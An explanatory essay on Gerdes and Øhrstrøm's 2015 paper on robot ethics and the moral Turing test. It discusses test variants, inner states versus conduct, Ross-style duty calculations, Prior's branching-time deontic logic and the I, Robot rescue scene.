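# Anne Gerdes and Peter Øhrstrøm on Robot Ethics and the Moral Turing Test

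## What is a moral Turing test, and what would passing it show?

A moral Turing test is a proposed way to judge whether a machine behaves morally. It adapts a game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, in which a judge reads typed answers and tries to tell a computer from a human. In the moral version, the judge considers moral opinions or moral conduct. The proposal belongs to machine ethics, the field that tries to make computers and robots capable of moral decisions. Researchers in the field use the term "artificial moral agents" for machines that act by moral standards or that people can judge by them, and they disagree about how much a machine needs to qualify as one.

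Anne Gerdes and Peter Øhrstrøm (2015) took up the proposal in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*. They asked whether a machine's behaviour is enough to judge it by, and whether a moral Turing test could help designers of moral machines. Gerdes is a philosopher at the University of Southern Denmark who writes on the ethics of robots, including military robots. Øhrstrøm is a logician at Aalborg University who works on the formal logic of time and on its founder, Arthur Prior.

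Gerdes and Øhrstrøm first presented the idea at the 2013 ETHICOMP conference on computing and ethics, in *Preliminary Reflections on a Moral Turing Test*. In separate work, Gerdes also applied it to warfare, using a "Moral Military Turing Test" to think about robots that kill without a human operator. She observed that soldiers bond with their machines and may sometimes have good reason to prefer a robot to a human, but she doubted that this was an argument for sending such robots to war. She argued that respect for the dead requires some individual to answer for the killing. The 2015 article considers social robots in general. It is a twelve-page conceptual paper with no experiment or working system, and Gerdes and Øhrstrøm call their considerations preliminary.

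### From Turing's game to a moral one

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He thought it absurd to settle the question by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think", since that would amount to an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must work out from typewritten replies which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later writers usually simplify the game to one computer, one human and a judge who must say which is the computer.

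Ethics has a similar problem with definitions, since philosophers disagree about what morality is. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed to avoid this disagreement by using a version of Turing's test in which the conversation is restricted to morality. If interrogators cannot identify the machine at better than chance, "the machine is, on this criterion, a moral agent", as Stahl quotes them in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004).

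That version rewards talking well, but a machine that talks well may still behave badly. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore proposed a second version, which Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) later repeated in *Why Machine Ethics?*. The interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying references removed. The machine fails if the interrogator identifies it more often than chance would predict. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, point out that the interrogator still reads about the actions instead of watching them, so the test moves only partly from talk to action. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm follow the second version in spirit. They want a test that brings out principles for evaluating actions, whereas Turing's original test measured "skills of articulation".

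A further problem led to the comparative moral Turing test. Suppose the descriptions concern wallets left on a train. The human hands in nine out of ten, and the machine hands in all ten. An attentive judge will soon recognise the machine by its honesty, so the machine will fail the test for behaving better than the human. Allen, Varner and Zinser concluded that distinguishability was the wrong thing to measure. They suggested asking the judge whether one agent is less moral than the other. The machine passes as long as the judge does not rank it below the human.

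### Three standards under one name

The 2015 paper uses the phrase "moral Turing test" for more than one requirement. It opens with Turing's criterion, that a judge cannot tell machine from human. It then describes the moral test as a check on whether a robot at least meets the ethical standards that human society normally accepts. Soon afterwards it requires the robot to do better than people.

The wallet example shows how far these criteria can diverge. A machine that keeps one wallet in ten, as the human did, is indistinguishable from the human and so passes Turing's criterion, but it has committed theft and fails the accepted standards of society. A machine that returns every wallet meets those standards whatever the human does. Whether it also outperforms the human depends on the human, since it can only equal a scrupulous person who returns every wallet too.

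Gerdes and Øhrstrøm have a practical reason for wanting a higher standard than human behavior. People will depend on robots for services in which safety matters, and a robot as fallible as a human being would not be good enough. They want reliable machines that follow the rules and are not distracted by "irrelevant" observations (the quotation marks are theirs) during a moral calculation. Allen and colleagues had also noted that indistinguishability from humans might be too low a standard. So a machine can fail Turing's criterion by behaving too well, or pass while behaving no better than people do.

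The 2015 paper says the comparative test establishes which agent is "unfailingly more moral" across a set of ethically relevant situations, and it cites Allen, Varner and Zinser for this. But Allen, Varner and Zinser set a weaker condition for passing, and later accounts have kept it. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, for example, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) state the condition as moral quality equal to or greater than the human's.

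The wording matters because a machine can be "no less moral" than a human on the whole while doing a few things the human would never do. Read strictly, "unfailingly more moral" requires the machine to do better than the human in every situation, so no machine can pass if the human acts as well as anyone could in even one of them. The requirement makes more sense as a goal for designers, and the paper does go on to recommend the comparative test as a tool for assessing risk on the way to what Allen, Varner and Zinser called "a morally praiseworthy agent".

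Making the test stricter reintroduces disagreement about ethics, a problem Gerdes and Øhrstrøm do not discuss. The original moral Turing test was attractive because it promised to avoid that disagreement by asking the judge only to guess which agent was the machine. A judge who must say which agent is *more moral* needs some view of what morality requires. Two judges with different views may rank the same pair of actions in opposite ways, so a good score now means that these particular judges approved.

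### Judging by conduct

In "As if", the first section of their 2015 paper, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm compare judging robots with judging people. Nobody can look into another person's mind, so we judge who is kind or honest by watching what people do. They argue that a woman who always acts in a morally appropriate way is a moral person, and ask why anyone should demand more of a robot.

This line of thought is useful to engineers because it lets them start work before philosophers settle whether a machine can be genuinely ethical. Allen and colleagues proposed to defer that question and look for ways of making machines "act as if they were moral agents". The three of them disagreed about whether a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, but they agreed that the programming could go ahead either way.

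The argument from people is weaker than it looks, though. One of the paper's own examples, a person who is generous "because she acts out of generosity", already includes a claim about her motive. A candidate might make the same donation to a hospital to win votes, and people who found out why would stop calling the candidate generous. In ordinary life we treat conduct as evidence of motive. It is good evidence because other people are built much as we are, and we know from our own case what usually motivates a gift. The same behaviour is much weaker evidence in a robot whose makers worked to have it pass for moral.

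### The case for inner states

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm set out the opposing case themselves. They say that the idea that acting well shows an agent to be good fits classical utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences and disregards the reasons behind them. Most moral philosophers, however, require more than good actions to call an agent good.

Aristotle distinguished being good from merely acting good. On his account, a good person has *phronesis*, a practical wisdom that people acquire through practice and show in how they judge a particular situation and take a stance in it. It is not a neutral skill that could serve any purpose. Kant located moral worth in the good will, the capacity to act from duty because one has reached a moral rule by reasoning. In the *Groundwork*, he gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges every customer a fair price because it is good for trade.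 The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it, so for Kant the act has no moral worth.

The philosopher John Searle raised an objection specific to computers. In his Chinese Room argument, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. When slips of paper with Chinese characters come in, the person matches the shapes against the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. Readers outside take the replies for those of a fluent speaker, but the person has not understood a word. Searle held that a computer that passes Turing's test likewise manipulates symbols that mean nothing to it. The 2015 paper quotes him: "Simulation is not duplication and syntax is not semantics". It also presents the view of Hubert Dreyfus, another critic of artificial intelligence, that moral reasoning makes sense only as part of a whole human life.

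In an ethical version of Searle's Chinese room, the slips would contain questions about broken promises and dying parents, and the room would return sound advice without anybody inside knowing what a promise is. Searle's argument, if it works, counts against saying that the machine understands morality, but it gives no reason to expect the machine to behave badly. Aristotle's point does give such a reason, since an agent without practical wisdom ought to fail sooner or later in a situation its rules did not foresee. A long and varied enough test might reveal that failure.

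### Moor's four kinds of agent

The paper's most recent supporting source is the philosopher James Moor's classification in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Moor starts with ethical impact agents, whose actions have moral consequences whether or not anyone intended them. Examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot jockeys in Qatar's camel races, which reduce the exploitation of children as jockeys.

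Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Moor mentions the device that warns a pilot of approaching ground, and the cash machine that checks an account before it pays out. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm give the example of a control system that blocks purchases when the pattern suggests fraud. Allen and colleagues recount that when Colin Allen arrived in California after driving from Texas, the card company's computer blocked him from buying petrol.

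Explicit ethical agents do the moral reasoning themselves. They identify the ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, work out what ought to happen, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor had to take his examples from fiction, citing Robby the robot in the film *Forbidden Planet* and Isaac Asimov's robots with their three laws, though he could imagine a real one distributing aid after a hurricane. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues later found 48 machines, some running and some only described in detail, that were explicitly sensitive to ethical variables in Moor's sense. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

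Gerdes and Øhrstrøm cite this scheme as evidence that inner states matter, since full agents differ from the other kinds by having inner features that make responsibility possible. They also follow Moor's advice to aim for explicit agents in limited domains and leave full agents to speculation.

Moor's views fit awkwardly with the first of these purposes, because he did not think a machine needs consciousness to do ethics. A chess program plays good chess without consciousness because it receives the right information and processes it well, and he saw no reason why ethics should be different. He even described explicit agents as acting *from* ethics and not merely according to it, which is very close to the distinction Kant drew with his shopkeeper. The 2015 paper instead describes the same agents as acting "because their programming causes them to do so" and not because they want to. That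 contrast comes from Hilary Putnam, but a note in the paper explains that he was reporting someone else's argument. Putnam himself thought that whether a robot is conscious calls for a decision more than a discovery. So Moor and Putnam, though both cited on the side of inner states, were a good deal less sure that machines lack anything essential.

### Reasoning about ethics and making ethical decisions

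The paper relies more on a distinction the computer scientist Drew McDermott made in *Why ethics is a high hurdle for AI* (2008) between ethical reasoning and ethical decision-making, because it shows exactly what a machine that passed the test might lack. Ethical reasoning means drawing conclusions from moral principles. It may require an enormous amount of computation, but it has the same structure as any other reasoning. Ethical decision-making involves a conflict between what is right and what is good for oneself, and it requires an agent who can sometimes choose the selfish option despite the moral rule.

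A program that allocates scarce doses of a drug among patients can weigh need against chances of recovery and produce a defensible list. A doctor with ten doses whose own daughter is eleventh on the list must decide whether to follow it, a decision the program never faces. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm connect this kind of freedom with responsibility, and later in the paper they attribute to Kant the related thought that people are responsible creatures because they are aware that they might act wrongly.

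Moor, by contrast, considered the view that moral freedom means overcoming a weak or selfish nature, and asked why a robot could not simply be built to resist temptation, "more like angels than we are". This seems a sound way to build useful machines, but it does not meet McDermott's condition, because a robot that cannot be tempted has not resisted anything.

The condition is also hard to reconcile with any test of behaviour. Kant's shopkeeper will reveal his motive when honesty is no longer profitable, but a machine with no interests of its own will never be exposed in this way. If it always chooses rightly, its record will look exactly like that of a saint who could have done wrong and never did. Both would get full marks on the comparative test, which requires unfailing moral superiority.

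Gerdes and Øhrstrøm accept that a robot does not have to be free to pass the moral Turing test. But they argue that it needs a *representation* of free choice, because moral reasoning makes no sense unless more than one future is open to the person whose action is in question. The robot must be able to treat "she keeps the promise" and "she breaks it" as both possible tomorrow, with neither settled in advance. They use Prior's model of branching time, in which one past leads to several possible futures, to represent these possibilities.

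### How far performance goes

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm take an engineering approach to the dispute over inner states. They write that consciousness, motives and intentions may all matter, but performance is all anyone has access to when judging the moral actions of humans or robots. They therefore argue that designers should look for empirically testable results and measure whether a robot *simulates* moral behaviour well enough.

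This claim is nearly right about humans but too strong about robots, because engineers can open a robot up and read its program. Moor also wanted to assess robots mainly by what they do and how well they justify it, but he allowed that their design and physical make-up could provide important evidence too. Critics such as Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject the test in favour of checking how a system reaches its decisions. Performance can still guide development in the meantime, since a team does not need a theory of consciousness to tell whether this year's care robot handles a confused patient better than last year's.

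*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) suggests that passing a moral Turing test indicates a degree of moral agency, just as success in Turing's original game is supposed to indicate a degree of intelligence. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm claim less for the test, and warn against confusing the reasoning it requires with autonomous ethical decision-making.

 

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm write that building a system that can pass "will only be one early step towards producing an artificial moral agent". A full ethical agent would need the mental states we normally attribute to human beings, which no score on the test can provide. Passing does not even prove that a machine is an explicit ethical agent, since in a narrow enough domain, built-in safeguards like those of a cash machine could produce the same conduct without moral reasoning. Designers who want a machine to reason morally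 have to build that reasoning in, and Gerdes and Øhrstrøm chose to do so with formal logic.

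## How would the machine work out what it ought to do?

In their book *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguished three ways to build moral reasoning into a machine, and Gerdes and Øhrstrøm adopt their classification. In a top-down approach, programmers write an ethical theory or a set of rules into the machine, which applies it to particular cases. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns acceptable behaviour from experience, for example through a neural network. A hybrid approach combines the two. Wallach and Allen's hybrid also draws on virtue ethics, because Aristotle's idea that people become good through habit fits the way a network changes with training.

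Gerdes and Øhrstrøm see difficulties in all three approaches. A learning machine needs "grown up" guidance, and its designers have to build in some means of telling right from wrong. The designers of a hybrid must also decide which virtues to include, and virtue ethicists have never produced a finite list. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm call the hybrid "rather futuristic" and concentrate on the top-down approach. They argue that people use rules when they explain their moral actions, and that ethical theories can be made to work at least in restricted domains. The first argument is weak, since someone who cites a rule to explain a kind act may never have thought of the rule before acting. Still, a machine that can state its rule has an obvious advantage in a test of moral reasoning.

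### Adding up duties

Their example of the top-down approach is a 2004 proposal by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, a team of one philosopher and two computer scientists. The team had started with a simpler program called Jeremy, which *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes as an implementation of Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure an action will bring each person, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely it is. Jeremy multiplies the two figures for each person, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total. But adding up pleasures can favour killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject.

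The team therefore turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. He listed seven: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation (making amends), gratitude (returning favours), justice (treating people as they deserve), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and self-improvement. Ross offered no method beyond intuition for settling conflicts among them. The 2004 proposal was to give each relevant duty a value, "the product of intensity, duration and probability", and then sum these values (at most seven) for each action.

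An everyday conflict, adapted from Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, shows how the sum works. A man has promised his elderly parents to clear their overflowing gutters tomorrow. That evening, a friend whose car has broken down rings to ask for a lift tomorrow, and he owes her a favour. The numbers below are invented. Intensity runs from −2 (a serious violation of the duty) to 2, duration is in days, and probability runs from 0 to 1.

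| Duty | Clear the gutters | Drive the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 |
| Beneficence | 1 × 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 |
| Gratitude | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 |

The beneficence figure for the gutters reflects an even chance of sparing the parents four days of damp. On these numbers he should clear the gutters. But if the forecast changes from four wet days to one, that figure falls from 2 to 0.5, the total falls to 1.5, and he should drive his friend instead. The method always gives a definite answer, but the answer is reliable only if the numbers are, and some of them are hard to make sense of. For example, it is much less clear how long a broken promise lasts than how long the damp does.

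Simple addition also makes a unit of one duty worth a unit of any other. Anderson and colleagues discuss a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it. They hold that the health worker should accept his decision because it is fully autonomous. On their scoring scale, accepting gets −2 for the preventable harm and +2 for respecting his autonomy, a total of 0. Trying again to change his mind gets +2 and −1, a total of 1, so it scores higher than accepting on these two duties.

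A heavier weight for autonomy would repair this case, but by 2006 Anderson and colleagues had concluded that fixed weights could not capture how the duties relate to one another. They had ethicists judge particular cases, then used machine learning to find a principle that fitted those judgments. Their medical ethics program, MedEthEx, dealt with one kind of dilemma, involving three duties and 18 possible cases, and needed only four of those cases to learn a principle that covered the rest. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm's 2015 paper cites this team for the theory-driven approach, but nine years earlier the team had already moved to a modest hybrid, which combined given duties with learned priorities but included no virtues.

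### Prior's logic of obligation

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm argue that any ethical theory built into the machine has to take account of time and possibility. For this they turn to Prior (1914–69), a New Zealander who used his logic of tenses to defend free will, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He also made important contributions to deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arthur Prior*.

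In 1949 Prior proposed that moral reasoning needs complete descriptions of the actual situation and of the relevant moral rules. Given both, he wrote, "our true present obligation could be automatically inferred". For the man with two appointments, the first description would include the promise, the phone call, the old favour and the weather. The second would include the rules about promises and favours, with every exception and order of priority. What he ought to do could then be deduced from the two descriptions. Prior made this conditional on somebody being able to attain such complete knowledge.

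Prior did not see that condition as a reason to give up on formal logic. In *The logic of obligation and the obligations of the logician*, an undated manuscript published decades after his death (Prior, 2012), he opposed the view that obligation has a logic which nobody can formalise. He thought a logician should be ready to "fight on the beaches" against such a claim.

### The choice as a branching diagram

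Gerdes and Øhrstrøm draw a situation S0, in which an agent must choose between two situations that could each come about tomorrow, S1 and S2. Four chronicles, or complete courses of events, run through the diagram. The paper leaves them abstract, but if S0 is the evening of the phone call, they might be these:

- c10: he clears the gutters, and his friend finds another lift.
- c11: he clears the gutters, and his friend is stranded.
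- c20: he drives his friend, and a neighbour clears the gutters.
- c21: he drives his friend, and the rain gets into the house.

Let p stand for "he clears the gutters". Prior's operator F(1) means "tomorrow", so F(1)p is "tomorrow he clears the gutters". M means "it is possible that", and MF(1)p is true at S0 if he clears them tomorrow on at least one chronicle. N means "it is necessary that", and NF(1)p is true only if he clears them on every chronicle. Something is necessary when its opposite is impossible, so N ≡ ¬M¬, where ¬ means "not" and ≡ means "is equivalent to".

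At S0, MF(1)p and MF(1)¬p are both true, and NF(1)p and NF(1)¬p are both false. He can clear the gutters or leave them, and neither is settled. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm require a robot to represent free choice in this way. They also write that S1 and S2 are both possible and "one of them is necessary". This makes sense if it means that one or the other has to happen, though the wording suggests that one is already settled. If s1 and s2 describe the two situations, the sensible reading is N(F(1)s1 ∨ F(1)s2), where ∨ means "or".

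How to treat F(1)p on its own, without M or N, is less obvious. Suppose two neighbours bet tonight on whether he will clear the gutters, and tomorrow he does. Most people would say that the neighbour who bet on him was right all along. The Ockhamist model, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, fits this way of talking. It makes a statement about tomorrow true or false relative to a chronicle, so F(1)p is true on c10 and c11 and false on c20 and c21. On any one chronicle he either clears the gutters tomorrow or does not, so F(1)¬p ≡ ¬F(1)p is a general law.

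Prior preferred the Peircean model, named after the American philosopher C. S. Peirce. In this model, "he will clear the gutters" is true tonight only if he clears them on every chronicle, so F(1)p means the same as NF(1)p. As long as the choice is open, "he will clear them" and "he will leave them" are both false, so the law fails and neither neighbour is right tonight.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm choose the Ockhamist model because it is closer to everyday reasoning and keeps "may", "will" and "must" apart. It also has an advantage for ethics that they do not mention. On the Peircean reading, "it ought to be that he will clear the gutters" would mean that it ought to be already settled tonight that he will clear them, which is more than his parents asked for.

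### What "ought" could mean

The remaining operator is O, "it is obligatory that". Prior rejected a utilitarian definition, on which an act is obligatory if it has the best total consequences, because the future depends on the choices of many free agents. If the man decides to clear the gutters, either chronicle c10 or c11 could still follow, depending on whether somebody else offers his friend a lift. Until the others have chosen, his act has no total consequences, so the problem is not just that he doesn't know them.

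A utilitarian can reply that people should go by *likely* consequences, as Jeremy did. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm accept that their system would need to do some reasoning about probabilities. Prior's objection therefore counts against defining obligation by the whole actual outcome. A machine could still weigh probable outcomes, though it would need to estimate what other free people will do.

Without a definition, a logician can still lay down how O relates to the other operators. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm discuss two candidate laws. The Kantian principle is that whatever is obligatory is possible:

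OF(x)p ⊃ MF(x)p

Here ⊃ means "if … then", and x is any length of time. The Hintikka principle, named after the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka, is that whatever is impossible is forbidden, which means that its negation is obligatory:

¬MF(x)p ⊃ O¬F(x)p

In their 2015 paper, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm treat these as separate proposals and leave open which such laws to accept. They do not derive either of the following results, but each derivation takes only a few lines.

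The Hintikka principle yields the Kantian one if nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. This is a standard axiom, OA ⊃ ¬O¬A, which Hansen, in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*, lists among the axioms of the first modern system of deontic logic. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that F(x)p is obligatory: OF(x)p.
2. By the axiom, it is not forbidden: ¬O¬F(x)p.
3. If F(x)p were impossible, the Hintikka principle would make it forbidden, which contradicts step 2.
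4. So F(x)p is possible: MF(x)p.

The reverse does not hold, because a system with no obligations would satisfy the Kantian principle but violate Hintikka's if anything were impossible.

The other result is stranger. Put ¬p in place of p in the Hintikka principle, and it becomes ¬MF(x)¬p ⊃ O¬F(x)¬p. The Ockhamist law allows ¬F(x)p to replace F(x)¬p on both sides, which gives ¬M¬F(x)p ⊃ O¬¬F(x)p. Since ¬M¬ is N and the double negation cancels, this is

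NF(x)p ⊃ OF(x)p

This means that whatever is unavoidable is obligatory. If a patient will die tomorrow whatever anyone does, then it ought to be the case that the patient dies tomorrow. A care robot that told the family this would do badly in a moral Turing test.

### Why Prior defended the principle

This oddity helps to explain why logicians dispute the principle, though they usually put the complaint in terms of the impossible. In 2012, Øhrstrøm and two colleagues asked, "What is the point in not permitting the impossible?" López-Astorga returns to the question in *Hintikka’s Theorem Does Not Hold in Non-Axiomatic Logic*. Non-Axiomatic Logic is a system for a computer program that has to reason from limited evidence, and it ranks statements by how much evidence supports them. Most forbidden acts, such as theft, are possible, and hardly anyone comes across a ban on something impossible.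 López-Astorga argues that the program would therefore always rank "possible" above "impossible" as an answer to the question of what sort of thing is forbidden.

People may well hear the principle that way, but this does not refute it. The principle is that everything impossible is forbidden, which is compatible with most forbidden things being possible.

Prior did not find this paradoxical, because the principle follows from a more basic rule that he found reasonable. The rule is that if one thing cannot happen without a second, and the second is forbidden, then the first is forbidden too. For example, if someone cannot drive to the coast without breaking a promise, and breaking it is forbidden, then so is the drive. In classical logic an impossible statement implies every statement, including those that describe forbidden acts. So if anything is forbidden, the impossible is forbidden too.

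The defence depends on the rule, which has awkward results. In its positive form, anything that follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. The legal philosopher Alf Ross (not the Ross of the seven duties) pointed out that "post the letter" implies "post the letter or burn it". If posting the letter is obligatory, so is posting or burning it, and a person can fulfil that second duty by burning it. Prior found a related paradox in 1954: doing something forbidden seems to commit a person to doing anything at all, so that a thief is also committed to adultery. Sven Danielsson later tried to block both paradoxes by restricting the rule with operators for what is still possible at a given time, much like M and N here. Hansen shows that both return once the agent has one more duty, such as writing a letter, so adding time to deontic logic does not by itself make it safe for a machine.

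Hansen himself suggests agreeing on what O means before changing the axioms. On one reading, OA means that A must be true if all the demands of some authority or body of rules are to be met. The obligation to post or burn the letter is then harmless, since anyone who meets the demand to post the letter has also posted or burned it. The same reading makes it less troubling to call the patient's death "obligatory". If the death happens on every chronicle, it also happens on those where everyone does their duty, and "obligatory" means no more than that. But the family would understand the word very differently, so a robot with this logic would also need a rule about which of its theorems to say aloud.

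### What the machine would still need to know

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm never define O. They suggest defining it, for each context, by a formalised set of rules and evaluative principles, but they do not write out such a set even for their own two-way choice. They also do not give the procedure for evaluating chronicles that they say moral reasoning requires. A machine with only M, N and F could work out that the man may clear the gutters or drive his friend. It would need something like the table of duties to tell him which he ought to do, and it would then face all the problems with that table's numbers.

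Gerdes and Øhrstrøm thought workable candidates for the logic were "not too far away" and that early prototypes might follow, though they built none. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia implemented a logic-based framework for ethical reasoning as a working program. It can represent a variety of ethical theories and uses linked models to assess the agent's surroundings, reason about its accountability and choose an action.

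Even with a better definition of O, Prior's condition of complete knowledge would remain. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm write that complete descriptions of the situation and the rules would require a God's-eye view, which no designer can have. Engineers encounter this difficulty as the frame problem, since they cannot formally specify everything that is relevant to a situation and nothing else.

Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, shows that the problem arises even with a single moral rule. He imagines a robot that must never knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot applies the rule perfectly, and refuses when told to knock down somebody else's red tower. But if it is told to turn towards that tower and go straight ahead, it drives into it, because nobody has given it the information that going straight will knock the tower down.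 The programmer can add that fact, but must then allow for a tower hidden behind another, or one that falls when its neighbour is hit. Even if the programmer could add every relevant fact, the robot would have so many possible consequences to check that it might never move.

People can make the problem worse by deceiving the robot. In Briggs's example, the operator tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, or that the owner has just given the tower away. If the robot believes this, it knocks the tower down. But if it stops believing anyone who has given it an unethical order, it becomes useless to an honest user who merely mixed up the towers. The moral rule is not at fault in any of these cases.

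The man's table of duties has a similar gap. Suppose his eighty-year-old father will climb the ladder himself if nobody comes. That matters more than anything in the table, but nothing in the formula would have led anyone to ask about it. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude that designers should settle for a restricted domain and a limited region of space and time, describe it in as much detail as they can, and expect to revise the system. With one wet day in the forecast, a program whose domain did not include ladders could work as designed and still send the man to drive his friend.

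## What could a machine that passed the test still get wrong?

Near the end of their paper, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm imagine a robot that has passed the comparative test by outperforming the human. It calculates correctly from the facts and from the ethical principles its designers gave it. They ask whether living with such a robot might still have consequences nobody should want to accept. Their example comes from the 2004 film *I, Robot*.

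The film is set in 2035, when polite household robots obey Asimov's three laws. Detective Spooner distrusts them because of an accident. A lorry knocked his car and another into a river, and a 12-year-old girl was trapped in the other car. A passing robot dived in and saved Spooner, having put his chance of survival at 45% and the girl's at 11%, according to the Lozier Institute's account of the plot. The girl drowned, and he dreams about her every night. He had wanted the robot to save her instead, according to IMDb's summary of the scene.

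### Why the robot's principles approve

On a utilitarian view, a robot that can rescue only one person should go to Spooner, because that saves 0.45 lives on average and going to the girl saves 0.11. Her survival would have to count for more than four times as much as his to change the answer, and her youth probably does not make it count that much. If she would live another 70 years after being rescued, an 11% chance of saving her is worth 7.7 years, and a 45% chance of saving Spooner is worth more than that as long as he has at least 18 years left.

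Gerdes and Øhrstrøm say that the robot's duty-based principles also permit the rescue, under the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine sometimes permits an agent to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a *means* to that good would be wrong. The girl's death was a side effect, because Spooner's rescue did not depend on it. If a second robot had pulled her out, Spooner would still have survived.

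But the doctrine only permits the robot to save Spooner and does not require it. It also permits saving the girl, since Spooner's death would then have been a side effect. Asimov's First Law does not help, because it forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and here one of them will drown whatever the robot does. Only the odds decide between Spooner and the girl, so the agreement between the two moral theories is less impressive than Gerdes and Øhrstrøm make it sound.

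Spooner is sure that a human would have saved the girl, though he does not accuse the robot of miscalculating. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm take him to mean that a human would have rejected the robot's whole system of moral reasoning and looked for a better one.

### Løgstrup's ethical demand

They turn to the Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup, whose book *The Ethical Demand* appeared in 1956, to explain what the calculation leaves out. Løgstrup starts from the fact that people depend on one another and can easily hurt one another. He says that trust comes before distrust, and that to trust someone is to put part of one's life in their power. The trusted person then faces an unspoken demand to "take care of the life that trust puts in our hands" (quoted in McMullin, *Trust in the World*), and must use that power for the other person's sake, not their own. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews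 of two books on Løgstrup, *Beyond the Ethical Demand* and *Concern for the Other*, describes the demand as radical, absolute and unfulfillable.

Løgstrup's ethical demand is unfulfillable because of a paradox: "What is demanded is that the demand should not have been necessary." Suppose a woman sees her elderly neighbour struggling with heavy shopping and carries the bags simply because the neighbour is tired. A week later she is in a hurry, reminds herself that she ought to help, and carries them again. The neighbour gets the same help, but this time the woman is thinking partly about what morality requires, so she is no longer acting entirely for the neighbour's sake.

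Kant would rank the two occasions the other way round, because she acts from duty only on the second. Løgstrup considers acting from duty second best. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm agree with him that it would be wrong for a person to be guided only by respect for the moral law. Løgstrup did not object to weighing arguments, but he thought ethics should also remind people of the concerns they put aside when they act, however good their reasons for doing so.

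Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude that the robot found the optimal solution but failed the ethical demand. The demand is hard to apply to the river, because it requires the robot to act for Spooner's sake and for the girl's but does not determine which of them to save. The demand also does not separate robots from people very well, since a human lifeguard who stopped to ask herself what she ought to do would fail to meet it too.

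Løgstrup's remark about concerns put aside gives Spooner a better complaint. The girl had a claim on the robot, but once it had calculated the chances at 45 to 11, it gave her claim no further weight. A human rescuer who made the same choice might well have gone on thinking about her, as Spooner does. This makes his anger understandable, but the complaint concerns the robot's attitude and does not show that saving Spooner was wrong. Judges who read a description of the rescue could not detect this fault.

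### From one drowning to every formal system

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm nevertheless conclude that any formal system of moral reasoning will have some unacceptable consequences in some situation. Human ethics therefore exceeds, they argue, "any formal system, i.e. any implementation" in principle. In their view, a machine might outperform people in a practical and limited sense, but never in general.

One scene from a film cannot establish this, because it shows at most that one system gives one bad answer, and a designer could change the system. The robot would have saved the girl if it had followed a rule to prefer a child unless the adult's chances were more than five times as good. Or the designer might have it respect the wishes of a victim who asks it to save somebody else first. That rule seems better because it takes account of Spooner's willingness to take the risk, which the robot left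 out of its calculation.

The best reply is that each revision creates new problems. Under the five-to-one rule, the robot would abandon a man with a 54% chance of survival for a child with an 11% chance. Under the other rule, it would obey a father who begs it to save a son who is almost certainly already dead. Designers can patch these cases too, and Gerdes and Øhrstrøm expect such revisions "again and again". Even if a system can handle every case anyone brings up, there may be no system that handles every possible case.

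Their claim has the same form as a theorem of Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of axioms that includes enough arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statement unproved. Adding that statement as an axiom produces a new system that leaves another true statement unproved. Gödel showed how to construct the unproved statement from the axioms, but Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who do not mention him, have no method for constructing the unacceptable case from the rules. Their claim is a reasonable expectation, supported by the fact that nobody can describe every relevant feature of the world in advance. The river case does not provide that support, because the robot there seems to have known what it needed to know.

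The phrase "any implementation" is broader still. It includes neural networks that learn from examples, which Gerdes and Øhrstrøm describe when they discuss bottom-up design. Nobody has written down such a network's morality as a set of formal rules, so an argument about what follows from explicit principles does not automatically apply to it.

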